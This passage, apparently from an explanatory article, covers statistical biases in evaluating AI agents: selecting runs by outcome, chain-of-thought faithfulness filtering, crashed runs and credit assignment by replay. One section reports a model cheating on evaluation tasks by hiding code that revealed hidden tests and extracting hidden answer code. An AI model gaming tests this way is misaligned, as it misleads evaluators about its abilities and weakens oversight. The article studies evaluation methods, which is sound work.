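The estimate rules out a large average effect but not large effects on particular tasks. The less common tool differs from one pairing to the next. Opening with a web search might also help on one task and hurt on another, and the two effects would cancel out. *REVEAL* (2026) found a mixture like this when it compared runs of the same task on a measure of consistency. Successful runs scored higher than failed ones on some tasks and lower on others. Tool names also leave out much of what an agent does, so a search for the right term and a search for the wrong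 one count as the same opening.

Finding that the first step doesn't predict success also doesn't rule out confounding at later steps. Suppose all 100 runs in the constructed example start with the same search tool, and which runs find the file early depends on luck in reading its results. The first tool then doesn't predict success, but comparing runs that tested with runs that didn't is as misleading as before.

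Lee also measured the gap in overlap during runs. It was −0.002 after 10% of the run, 0.011 after 25%, 0.012 after 50%, 0.015 after 75% and 0.039 at the end. Because the gap first becomes statistically significant at 75%, he concludes that agents drift away gradually and that no single early mistake decides the result. But the 50% and 75% figures are almost identical, and the 75% figure is well within the interval around the 50% figure (−0.002 to 0.026). The clear rise comes in the last quarter, when an agent that is about to succeed writes its results and declares the task done. Gradual drift could produce this pattern, but so could a measure that partly reflects whether the run finished properly.

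A measure based on unordered tool names could also miss an early divergence. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary their order. Lee tried measures that account for order and found similar but statistically weaker results. As a direct test, he proposes splitting each run into two branches at the 75% point and steering one back towards the usual tools.

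### What mixed-outcome tasks leave out

Restricting the comparison to tasks with both successful and failed runs changes the measured size of an effect, even when the action was assigned at random. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts each of 1,000 similar tasks twice, starting one attempt with a search and the other by reading the documentation. It succeeds 90% of the time after a search and 70% of the time after reading the documentation, and the outcomes of the two attempts are independent.

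| | Documentation run succeeds | Documentation run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search run succeeds | 630 | 270 |
| Search run fails | 70 | 30 |

Only 340 of the 1,000 tasks have mixed outcomes. Among these, the run that opened with a search succeeded 79% of the time and the other run 21%, a gap of 59 points where the true effect is 20 points. If the two openings were equally good, the mixed tasks would split evenly, so this selection doesn't create an effect where none exists. An analyst can also recover the odds ratio from the mixed tasks. Across all tasks, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) are 9 after a search and 2.33 after the documentation, a ratio of 3.9. Only the search run succeeded on 270 of the mixed tasks, and only the documentation run succeeded on the other 70, which gives the same ratio. But the 59-point gap applies only to the mixed tasks.

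Lee's regression gives an odds ratio of 1.24 for an extra 0.060 of overlap. If this effect were causal and the same for every task, it would raise a success rate of 50% to about 55%, but it would raise 2% only to 2.5% and 98% only to 98.4%. Tasks near either extreme would hardly benefit, and they make up most of the benchmark. In Lee's data, 65.0% of pairings failed all three runs and 12.5% succeeded in all three.

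There is also little reason to expect the same effect on tasks that an agent always fails or always solves. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Claude 4 Sonnet had to copy tasks from a software project into a table of 116 rows. The model did not look through all the relevant files and produced only 91 rows. If an agent stops short like this every time, steering it towards the usual tools will not supply the missing rows. On tasks that an agent always solves, a new requirement can't raise the success rate and may lower it, for instance by using up steps the agent needed elsewhere.

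Lee limits his causal claim to mixed-outcome pairings but suggests that the mechanism may extend further. Average overlap rises from 0.525 in pairings that always failed to 0.585 in the failed runs of mixed pairings, 0.644 in their successful runs and 0.665 in pairings that always succeeded. The step from 0.585 to 0.644 compares runs of the same model on the same task. The other two steps compare different models and tasks, so they are subject to the confounding that he designed his study to remove.

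The groups depend on how many runs the evaluator collects. An agent that succeeds on a task 5% of the time has an 86% chance of failing all of its first three runs, so in some of the pairings that Lee attributes to a lack of capability, the agent may be able to succeed, but only rarely. Gill and colleagues ran each task ten times before discarding tasks where every run had the same result, which gives tasks that agents seldom solve a better chance of staying in the sample.

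## What changes when runs are kept or dropped by their result?

Evaluators who restrict a comparison to mixed-outcome tasks are selecting tasks by their results, and evaluators also select individual runs this way. Some read only the successes to learn what works, some sample equal numbers of successes and failures, and some discard runs in which the agent cheated or the software crashed. All of these choices can cause *conditioning bias*, the error from restricting or splitting a comparison by something the process under study helped produce. The harm depends on what the evaluator then calculates.

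### Two routes to one answer

In a constructed example, an agent attempts a task 100 times and has two ways to solve it. It can find the answer in online documentation, which loads in half of the runs, or work it out from the source code, which it understands in half of the runs. Whether the documentation loads is independent of whether the agent understands the code, and either way is enough to solve the task.

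| | Understands the code | Does not understand the code |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation loads | 25 succeed | 25 succeed |
| Documentation does not load | 25 succeed | 25 fail |

Across all 100 runs, the documentation loaded half the time, whether or not the agent understood the code. Among the 75 successful runs, it loaded in 50 (67%). It loaded in 25 of the 50 successes where the agent understood the code (50%) and in all 25 where the agent did not (100%).

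The agent does not try harder to reach the documentation when it can't work out the code, but an evaluator who read only the successful runs might conclude that it does. Success is a collider here, and the evaluator has left out the 25 runs in which both of its causes were absent.

The statistician Joseph Berkson described this problem in hospital patients in 1946. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins explain in *A structural approach to selection bias* that two diseases unrelated in the population can be related among hospital patients if both make admission more likely. They point out that more data will not help, because only chance associations shrink as the sample grows. Selecting on a consequence of the collider also causes the bias. In their example, doctors prescribe a drug for heart disease, so a study of people who take it is mostly a study of people with the disease. Similarly, an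 evaluator who studies only the patches that developers merged is mostly studying successful runs.

The bias can also appear among failures. If a run succeeded only when the documentation loaded and the agent understood the code, 25 runs would succeed and 75 would fail. Among the failures, the documentation would have loaded in none of the 25 runs where the agent understood the code and in half of the 50 where it didn't. The successes would show no pattern, since both conditions hold in all of them.

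Sometimes the successes are free of bias even though both causes vary. Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time when the documentation doesn't load and it doesn't understand the code, 40% with either advantage and 80% with both, so that each advantage doubles its chances. Among successes, the documentation then loaded 67% of the time whether or not the agent understood the code. Among failures, it loaded 25% of the time when the agent understood the code and 43% when it did not. Evaluators seldom know in advance how the causes combine, so a relationship between two features within one outcome group is weak evidence that one affects the other.

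### Judging reasoning only when the answer is right

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured how a faithfulness score changes when researchers keep only correct answers. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. One way to test it is to change a step and see whether the answer changes as it should.

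Some analyses cover only correct answers. Pan and Pan, who reviewed 18 papers, give the example of Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for shortcuts in correct answers to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. This filter changes the population that the score describes, from all answers to only correct ones. It is appealing because it is hard to say what a faithful wrong answer should look like.

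Pan and Pan's causal model has seven variables:

- D, the difficulty of the problem
- S, whether the model has a shortcut to the answer
- R, whether it relies on its written reasoning
- T, whether that reasoning is correct
- C, whether the answer is correct
- I, whether the experimenter makes a change that should alter the answer
- A, whether the answer then changes as it should, which they call compliance

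The filter keeps only cases where C = 1, and it can raise measured compliance in two ways:

```
collider:     R  →  C  ←  S
difficulty:   C  ←  D  →  A
```

Reasoning and a shortcut can each lead to the same answer, as the code and the documentation can. If each is independently available half the time, either is enough for a correct answer, and the model complies exactly when it relies on its reasoning, compliance is 50% across all answers and 67% among correct ones. Differences in difficulty could also raise compliance among correct answers without any shortcut, because correct answers come disproportionately from easy problems, where compliance may be higher.

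The size of the gap doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Compliance across all answers is E[A], the average of A when compliance counts as 1 and non-compliance as 0. Among correct answers it is E[AC]/E[C]. Subtracting one from the other gives:

```
gap = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A]
    = (E[AC] − E[A]·E[C]) / E[C]
    = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)
```

Cov(A, C), the covariance, is positive when compliance and correctness tend to occur together. This is an algebraic identity, so it needs no assumptions about causes. The same gap can also be written in terms of the two outcome groups:

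```
gap = P(C = 0) × [compliance among correct − compliance among incorrect]
```

The filter therefore matters most when failures are common and differ greatly from successes. If 95% of answers are correct, the filter can raise the score by at most five points.

To measure the gap, Pan and Pan needed to know whether a model complied even when its original answer was wrong. They generated arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, then changed one intermediate result and used a program to calculate the correct answer to the edited problem. They tested four models that made some errors, using temperature 0, and scored missing or unreadable answers as non-compliant.

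| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Compliance, all answers | Compliance, correct answers | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

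GLM-5.3 complied in 299 of 515 runs with correct answers (58.1%) and 208 of 485 runs with incorrect ones (42.9%). Multiplying this 15.2-point difference by the 48.5% of answers that were wrong gives the 7.4-point gap between the compliance rate among correct answers and the rate among all answers. There was no gap on a set of logic problems where GLM-5.3 was 99.5% accurate.

The experiment is a somewhat indirect test of faithfulness. Pan and Pan gave the model the original and edited problems as separate prompts, so a compliant answer is a correct answer to the edited problem. A model that can solve one version can likely solve the other, so the covariance should be positive. This makes the result less informative about whether written reasoning drives a model's answers, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the filter.

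### Why Pan and Pan do not blame a collider

Pan and Pan next asked how much of the gap goes with the number of operations in a problem that they could edit, which they used as a rough measure of difficulty. Covariance splits exactly into a part between groups of problems and a part within them:

```
Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D])  +  E[Cov(A, C | D)]
```

Differences in operation count (D) account for 3.15 of GLM-5.3's 7.36 points, or 42.8% (interval 26.8% to 69.1%). The other 4.21 points come from problems with the same operation count.

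The 42.8% share does not estimate the effect of difficulty. The share was 26.6% when Pan and Pan grouped the same answers by how far the edit moved the correct answer. Operation count is also an uneven measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3's compliance fell from 92% on problems with one editable operation to 32% on those with seven, then rose to 55% on those with eleven.

Pan and Pan do not attribute the remaining 57.2% to the collider, the other path in the causal model, because the collider requires the AI model to use shortcuts and they detected none in these runs. They had planted possible shortcuts by including a suggested answer in the problems. The suggestion was right about 70% of the time. Their detector flagged a run only if the model gave the suggested answer and either mentioned the suggestion or got the problem wrong. It would miss a model that copied a correct suggestion without mentioning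 it, so the finding of no shortcuts doesn't rule out a collider.

Their simplest shortcut model also fits badly. It predicts gaps of 11.7 to 56.3 points, while the observed gaps are 1.6 to 7.4 points, and for one model it implies a negative probability of having a shortcut. Differences in difficulty that operation count doesn't capture may explain some of the remainder, but the data aren't sufficient to tell.

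In a separate small test, Pan and Pan told models to rely on a stated "definitive" value. In all 12 cases where the value was wrong, DeepSeek-v4-pro followed it and answered incorrectly. In one case, it worked out the correct answer and then replaced it with the stated value. Keeping only runs with correct answers would remove this clear example of an answer that departs from the written reasoning.

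Pan and Pan recommend scoring all answers whenever compliance can be measured for every answer. They select among different problems, with one scored response to each version, whereas an evaluator with repeated runs selects among attempts at one problem. The identity still holds for repeated runs. In the table of 100 runs, the agent tested its code in 40% of all runs and 53% of successful ones. This 13-point gap is the 40% failure rate multiplied by the 33-point difference in testing rate between successful and failed runs.

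The 7.4 points and the 42.8% do not carry over to repeated runs of one task. Those runs all have the same operation count, so the between-group part of the gap would be zero, and any gap would have to come from differences between runs. Collider bias could contribute to that gap, as could early luck that affected both the feature and the result.

### Sampling equal numbers of successes and failures

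Choosing similar numbers of successes and failures distorts success rates, as in the earlier sample of 30 each, but preserves the odds ratio. Suppose an evaluator keeps all 40 failures from the table of 100 runs and a random half of the 60 successes, and the sample happens to match the expected counts.

| | All 100 runs | Half the successes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tested: succeeded, failed | 32, 8 | 16, 8 |
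| Did not test: succeeded, failed | 28, 32 | 14, 32 |
| Success rate with testing | 80% | 67% |
| Success rate without testing | 47% | 30% |
| Odds ratio | 4.57 | 4.57 |

The odds ratio stays at 4.57 because discarding half the successes halves the odds of success in both rows, from 4 to 2 with testing and from 0.875 to 0.4375 without. In general:

```
odds in sample = odds in all runs × (share of successes kept / share of failures kept)
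```

The final factor is the same for every kind of run, so it cancels when the analyst divides one row's odds by the other's. An evaluator who knows the two shares can also recover the success rates. For example, counting each of the 16 sampled successes twice gives 32 successes and 8 failures, which restores the original 80% success rate.

Epidemiologists rely on this property in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't. If the disease is rare, a random sample of the population would contain very few cases, so researchers choose people by outcome instead. They can then analyze the data with logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds. Prentice and Pyke (1979) showed in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* that an analyst can fit this model as if the study had followed people forward in time, and still get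 valid odds ratios and standard errors. The same analysis works for runs sampled by outcome. It recovers the association between testing and success but does not remove confounding.

The choice of runs within each outcome group must not depend on the feature being studied. *A structural approach to selection bias* describes a hypothetical study of oestrogen and heart attacks in which the comparison group, women without heart attacks, includes too many with hip fractures. Because oestrogen protects against fractures, the group includes too few women who take it, and oestrogen appears to cause heart attacks even if it has no effect on them.

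An evaluator could easily make the same mistake by favoring failed runs with test output, which are easier to diagnose. Suppose the evaluator reads all 60 successful runs, all 8 failed runs that included tests and only 8 of the 32 failed runs that did not. The odds ratio between testing and success falls from 4.57 to 1.14, so nearly all of the association disappears.

Even a random sample may waste information. Cain and Breslow (1988) warn that analysing only random subsamples of diseased and healthy people gives unbiased estimates but can be highly inefficient, partly because it ignores what researchers already know about everyone else. Software can often record a simple feature such as testing for every run, while people read only some runs for subtler features. The analyst should then use the complete record for testing. Because only two in ten randomly chosen failures will have tested,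 the evaluator may also want to read extra runs from that small group and weight them to correct for the oversampling.

Sampling equal numbers of successes and failures does not preserve relationships between features. If the documentation example had 300 runs, 225 would succeed and 75 would fail. Keeping a random third of the successes gives 75 of each. In this sample, the documentation loaded in about 50% of the runs where the agent understood the code and 25% of the others, though loading the documentation and understanding the code are unrelated across all 300 runs. The relationship reverses among the successes alone, so an analyst could reach either conclusion from the same agent by changing how many failures to include.

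### Runs in which the agent cheats

Some runs reach the expected result by cheating, and the evaluator has to decide what to do with them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a disallowed strategy. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

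METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before the final scoring.

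| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relies instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model is not far ahead of the state of the art.

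In a constructed example of six runs on a long task, the model cheats in three, succeeds honestly in one and fails honestly in two. Its success rate is 17% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 33% if they discard the cheating runs and 67% if they count cheating as success.

An evaluator may want to know how often the model would succeed if it could not cheat. As with the runs that never tested, nobody saw what the three cheating runs would have produced without cheating. The success rate for these six runs could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if the cheats are counted as failures, to 67%, if they are counted as successes. This range is correct only if the reviewers caught every cheat.

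Discarding the cheating runs also assumes that the groups are comparable, meaning that the cheating runs would have succeeded honestly as often as the others did. The resulting success rate would be too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, and too low if it cheats to save time on tasks it could have solved honestly.

Discarding runs can also remove whole tasks. If the model cheats in all six runs of a task, that task contributes nothing to the curve. METR lost all its data on several long tasks this way. Those tasks would have provided much of the evidence about where the curve falls to 50%, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

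Counting cheating as failure is the natural way to measure how often the model completes a task as instructed. That rate depends on the model's behaviour as well as its ability. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a clearer instruction could change the 11.3-hour figure even if the model's ability stayed the same.

### Runs that crash or go missing

METR disclosed how it treated the cheating runs and what difference this made. Evaluators seldom give similar information about runs that crash or produce no usable result. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported alongside its main score how many runs had failed to complete, hit an error or been skipped.

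The repositories handle these runs differently. In 11 cases, the code silently counts serious failures in the score. In 31 it drops them without showing how many, and in 9 it logs them but does not show them beside the score. One repository has two scoring paths and is counted twice. AgentBench, for instance, leaves runs with errors out of its accuracy calculation, while the coding benchmark for the tool aider counts them as failures, so the same crash would lower an agent's score only on aider's benchmark.

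Masters and colleagues chose the repositories to cover several kinds of software that compute published scores, so their finding is not an estimate for every public collection of agent runs. They also found partial exceptions, such as Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK government. It stops by default when a run has an error, but evaluators often choose a setting that lets it continue without counting the errors by type.

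Dropping runs that produced no result can change a comparison between agents. Masters and colleagues compared public SWE-Bench-Verified results for SWE-agent and Agentless, both using the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 issues, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are excluded. Excluding them makes SWE-agent look better than it should, since not producing a patch may well be one of the ways it fails.

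Missing runs can also bias a randomised experiment, because the runs go missing after randomisation. *A structural approach to selection bias* illustrates this with a drug trial. If side effects make some treated patients drop out, and severe illness also makes patients drop out, the treated patients who remain will tend to be less ill than the untreated ones, so the drug will look helpful even if it has no effect on the illness.

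Something equivalent might happen with agents when logs are too large. In a final constructed example, an evaluator randomly assigns 100 runs to test their code and 100 not to. Testing has no effect on success. In each group, 50 runs get stuck early, and 10 of them succeed. Of the other 50, 40 succeed, so the true success rate is 50% in both groups. But testing and getting stuck both make logs longer, and the evaluator's software loses any log above a certain size. It loses the logs of 40 runs that tested and got stuck, 8 of which succeeded, and no others.

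The evaluator now has 60 runs with testing, of which 42 succeeded. That is 70%, which looks like a gain of 20 points over the other group's 50%. If the lost runs count as failures instead, the rate with testing is 42%, which looks like a loss of 8 points. An evaluator who knows that 40 runs are missing can calculate that the true rate lies between 42% and 82%, so testing may have made no difference, but someone who sees only the 70% has no reason to suspect a problem.

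## Which step caused the failure?

After a failed run, an evaluator who wants to improve the agent usually reads the record to find where it went wrong. This rarely identifies the step that caused the failure, because most runs, including successful ones, contain several steps that look like mistakes. A more precise approach is to ask how much each step changed the run's chance of success.

The *prefix value*, V(h), is the probability that a run will succeed if the same agent continues it from prefix h. Before the first step, it equals p, the agent's success rate on the task. At the end, it is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. In a failed run of T steps, the falls in prefix value, minus any rises, therefore add up to p:

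```
[V(h0) − V(h1)] + [V(h1) − V(h2)] + ... + [V(hT−1) − V(hT)]  =  V(h0) − V(hT)  =  p
```

All the values in between cancel. Every failed run contains this net fall, even if chance alone decided the result.

### A run decided by coin flips

In a constructed example, a run consists of five fair coin flips and succeeds if at least three are heads, so p is 50%. One failed run goes as follows.

| Flip | Result | Prefix value after the flip | Change in points |
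|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 50% | |
| 1 | Tails | 31% | −19 |
| 2 | Heads | 50% | +19 |
| 3 | Tails | 25% | −25 |
| 4 | Heads | 50% | +25 |
| 5 | Tails | 0% | −50 |

The biggest fall comes at the last flip, although that coin was no worse than the others. The size of a fall reflects how much the outcome still depended on that step, so a big fall doesn't necessarily mean the step was a bad mistake.

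Grouping many of these runs by outcome produces a seemingly strong finding. If the first flip is heads, the run needs at least two more heads from four flips and has a 69% chance of getting them. If the first flip is tails, it needs at least three, and the chance is 31%. Because half of all runs succeed, the first flip is also heads in 69% of successes and 31% of failures. After that flip, the average prefix value is already 57% among runs that go on to succeed and 43% among those that go on to fail.

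The first flip affected the result, since heads instead of tails adds 37.5 percentage points to the chance of success. But the runs did not differ in ability, because they all came from the same process and started with the same 50% chance. Whether the finding is useful depends on what the flip represents. A developer can try to make the agent choose the better of two actions, but the agent may have no control over whether an outside server responds.

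### How success changes the observed actions

Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship between an action's effect and how often it appears among successes. Let P(a | h) be the probability that the agent takes action a after prefix h, and V(h, a) the probability that the run succeeds once it has done so. The probability that the agent takes a and then succeeds is P(a | h) × V(h, a). Dividing by V(h), the probability of success through any action, gives the share of successes that took a:

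```
P(a | h, success)  =  P(a | h) × V(h, a) / V(h)
```

V(h) is the average of V(h, a) over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how often it takes each. An action that is better than this average is therefore more common among successful runs from prefix h than among all runs from h, and a worse action is less common.

In the earlier constructed example, half of the 100 runs started with a search and 70% of those succeeded, while the overall success rate was 60%. The share of successes that started with a search is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.6, or 58%. The runs shared the same prefix and their openings differed only by chance, so apart from sampling error, the rise from 50% to 58% reflects an effect of the opening.

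Developers use this relationship when they train agents to imitate their own successful runs. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that if the agent learns the success-conditioned probabilities exactly, its success rate cannot fall. He also shows how much it gains by changing its choice at a single prefix:

```
relative gain = (standard deviation of V(h, a) / average of V(h, a))²
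```

For the choice between searching and reading the documentation, the average success rate is 60% and the standard deviation is 10 points. The relative gain is 2.8%, which raises the success rate to 61.7%. Always searching would raise it to 70%. Russo gives a more extreme case, in which two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. A small difference in how often an action appears among successes therefore means the choice had little effect on the agent's average success rate.

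This reasoning applies at a shared prefix. When an evaluator compares whole runs, successes also contain more of the prefixes from which success was likely:

```
P(h | success)  =  P(h) × V(h) / p
```

In the example of 100 runs, testing had no effect on success, whether or not a run found the right file early. Among runs that found it early, 60% tested, and the rate was the same among their successes. Among the other runs, both rates were 20%. But 40% of all runs tested, compared with 53% of all successes. This difference came entirely from the mix of prefixes, since early finders made up half of all runs but 83% of successes.

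Russo warns of a related error when agents are trained to imitate successful runs. Those runs succeeded partly through luck in the environment, which an agent can't reproduce by copying their actions. In the example with two routes to an answer, the documentation loaded in 67% of successes but only half of all runs. After the agent trained on those successes, the documentation would still load only half the time. Russo notes that the problem does not arise when a model only generates text, because each action just adds a token and the environment contributes no randomness.

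### Judging a step after seeing the ending

Evaluators often ask a *judge*, either a person or a language model, to read a failed run and name the step responsible. The judge usually sees everything that happened after that step. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the judgement unreliable as an estimate of the step's effect. To estimate what would have changed if the agent had acted differently, an analyst should condition only on what happened before that step.

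Given that prefix, fresh sampling noise determines the agent's next action, as in a randomised trial. Later steps and the final result depend on that action, but also on later luck and hidden features of the task. They are therefore colliders, and holding them fixed can create a false relationship between the action and these other causes. He and colleagues' argument requires independent sampling noise, a reproducible environment, and a recorded prefix that determines everything the agent sees. The last condition fails if the agent's software drops part of the context during the run.

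In the coin-flip example, getting heads rather than tails on the first flip raises the chance of success by 37.5 percentage points before the other flips are known. Once the other four results are known, the first flip either decided the outcome or made no difference. It was decisive only if the others contained exactly two heads, which happens 37.5% of the time. Someone who knows the ending might therefore blame the first flip in one run and dismiss it in another, although the same result had the same effect on the odds in both. With an agent, even the recorded ending doesn't reliably show whether a step was decisive, because a different action could have led to different later steps.

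He and colleagues predicted that judges who can see later steps would place the blame later. They tested this on runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a software issue. They kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only whether it could see the steps after the one it was scoring. Showing the later steps moved the blame later in 59 of 70 runs, earlier in one and not at all in ten. The average shift was 54% of the run's length. Three different judge models showed the same pattern on 23 runs, with average shifts of 39% to 53%.

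This test compares each judge's verdicts on the same run, so it doesn't require knowing the true cause. It shows that the verdict depends on later steps, but not that a verdict reached without them is correct. Later steps can also reveal facts that were already true, such as that the agent had opened the wrong file. The blame nearly always moved to a later step, although such facts might be expected to move it back to the step where the agent opened the file.

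When the main judge could see the whole run, 90% of the steps it chose handled or revealed a correct file, compared with 41% of all steps. He and colleagues conclude that the judge picked steps relevant to the task, without evidence that those steps changed the result. This preference for such steps was less consistent than the shift in blame, and only two of the three judge models clearly showed it on the shared runs.

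A judge that is told a run's outcome does not necessarily copy it into its scores. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a scoring model that knows how each run ended. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the type of step explained several times more of the variation in the model's scores than the outcome did. The model gave the same score to actions that had no effect on the environment, whether the run succeeded or failed. This is good evidence that the model did not simply copy the outcome, but it does not show that the scores match each step's effect on success.

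### Continuing failed runs from saved states

Shen and colleagues measured prefix values directly by restarting an agent partway through its failed runs. They restored the files and software to their state after a given step, gave the agent its recorded history and let it continue with new sampling noise. They used the share of continuations that succeeded as their estimate of the prefix value. The estimate excluded the original run's outcome, so bad luck after that step in the original run did not bias it.

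To rebuild each state, they repeated the recorded commands in a fresh environment and checked that the outputs and changed files matched the record. They ignored harmless differences such as timestamps but discarded a run if anything else differed. They could rebuild 70 of the 94 runs they initially selected, so the results leave out some tasks whose commands give unpredictable output.

They studied 47 failed runs from the 21 tasks the agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts. If a run had almost no chance of success from the start, there is little to learn about where it lost that chance. They first ran eight continuations from each of a series of points in each run. They then looked more closely wherever the success rate fell sharply, using up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest fall. The study took 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 per failed run.

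In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the damaging step was an ordinary file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the code. Nine of the 32 continuations from before the search succeeded, compared with none of the 32 from after it. Across the 47 runs, the largest fall in success rate typically came 28% of the way through. In 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit, so the agent had often gone wrong before it changed any code.

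In 30 of the 47 runs, however, no single step accounted for half of the total loss. The chance of success fell over several steps, so there is no good answer to the question of which one caused the failure. Shen and colleagues find it more reliable to identify the point after which the agent almost never succeeds. They could identify that point in all 47 runs, using a statistical upper limit of 15% on the remaining chance of success.

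They then had four language models mark the first mistake in each run. The models marked 95 different steps. Shen and colleagues measured the change at each step using at least 16 continuations from before it and at least 16 from after it.

| Fall in success rate at the marked step | Marked steps |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Less than 20 points | 27 |
| 20 points or more | 4 |

Each result in this table is noisy, and some of the 64 steps could have caused small drops in the chance of success. But if a step cut that chance from 50% to 20%, a comparison of 16 continuations on each side of the step would miss the drop about one time in twenty. The steps the judges marked therefore rarely caused large drops. The two newest judges also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

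Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers identified the step with the largest measured fall. This is limited evidence against the labels, because the measured location is itself uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves with a known largest fall, it found the exact step only 28% of the time. The direct measurements at the marked steps are stronger evidence against the labels.

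Prefix values can help decide when an agent should start again, which is when a fresh attempt with the remaining steps is more likely to succeed than continuing. Shen and colleagues found such a point in 30 of the failed runs and made eight fresh attempts for each, using only the steps that remained. These attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The estimated gain of 13 percentage points is optimistic because it assumes that a controller would never interrupt a run that would have succeeded. In a separate calculation, restarting wherever a judge had marked a mistake lowered the overall success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because it interrupted such runs.

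Measuring a whole curve takes far more computation than trying the task again, so it makes sense mainly for research. The results also depend on the agent's step limit. About 31% of continuations ran out of steps, and some late falls may only reflect a lack of remaining steps. When Shen and colleagues gave the agent its full step budget again on ten runs, the largest fall stayed within three steps of its original position in six of them. Their results for the judges were similar on 60 failed runs by a smaller model, but that model ran out of steps much more often.

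### What a fall in prefix value can miss

A prefix value compares what happened with what the same agent would have done on average, so it can miss a mistake that the agent always makes. Suppose an agent never tests its code, although testing would raise its success rate from 40% to 70%. Skipping the test doesn't lower the prefix value, because the 40% already includes the effect of skipping it. On a task the agent never solves, the curve is flat at zero and doesn't show which step to change.

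The prefix value can also fall because of what the environment returns. He and colleagues explain that the change at each step combines this effect with the effect of the action compared with the agent's usual choice. If a sensible search returns an unhelpful result, the value may fall even though a better agent would have made the same search. To separate the two effects, an analyst needs to know the chance of success after the action but before its result.

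Many effects are too small to measure with a practical number of replays. He and colleagues also replayed runs, using eight continuations from each of 190 prefixes on 38 tasks. Of the 190 estimated effects, 5.3% were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. If each continuation either succeeds or fails, a fall in the success rate from 60% to 40% has a standard error of about 24 percentage points with eight continuations on each side of the comparison.

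The agent's behaviour also limited what He and colleagues could find. For about half of the prefixes, all continuations had the same result, and differences between tasks explained much more of the remaining variation than the position of a step did. The judge and the replays identified different steps in 97% of cases, but they do not count this as evidence against the judge, because a noisy reference would produce a similar figure.

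### Comparing credit signals with replays

Developers often want a cheap score for each step, called a *credit signal*, so that training can reward useful actions more than harmful ones. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, compared two such signals with replays of an agent in ALFWorld. At each turn, Zhang restored the state and compared the action the agent had taken with four alternatives, continuing three times after each:

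```
replayed contrast = success rate after the original action
                    − average success rate after four alternatives
```

Zhang also repeated the original action, to avoid comparing its recorded result, which could have been lucky or unlucky, with fresh runs of the alternatives. The alternatives came from the same agent at the same prefix. Their source matters because, as *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) explains, the standard of comparison can change with the original action if somebody chooses an alternative after seeing that action. A poor action could then look good simply because its alternative was worse.

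Of the 2,034 turns Zhang examined, 1,768 yielded four distinct valid alternatives. The other 266 (13%) did not, even after up to 300 draws from the agent, so their contrasts were undefined. Some of these turns may still have had one, two or three plausible alternatives, so the share with none may be lower than 13%. The agent probably chose the same few actions nearly every time, in which case we can learn little from its ordinary behaviour about what would happen if it acted differently.

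The first signal was a score of −1, 0 or 1 from a larger language model acting as a judge. Within a typical run, the score's rank correlation with the replayed contrasts was 0.114 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.168), where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the two rankings. The second signal used the probability that the agent's own model gave to an action after being told how the run ended. Its correlation was 0.019 (interval −0.109 to 0.081), so Zhang found no detectable relationship.

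The second signal resembles the probability of an action among successes, P(a | h, success). Recovering the action's effect from this requires dividing it by P(a | h), the action's probability before the result is known. But the signal is divided by its average over the whole run, so an action can score highly just because the model was already likely to choose it. Zhang's results fit this explanation. The more likely an action was beforehand, the more its signal tended to exceed its replayed contrast, with a typical rank correlation of 0.75.

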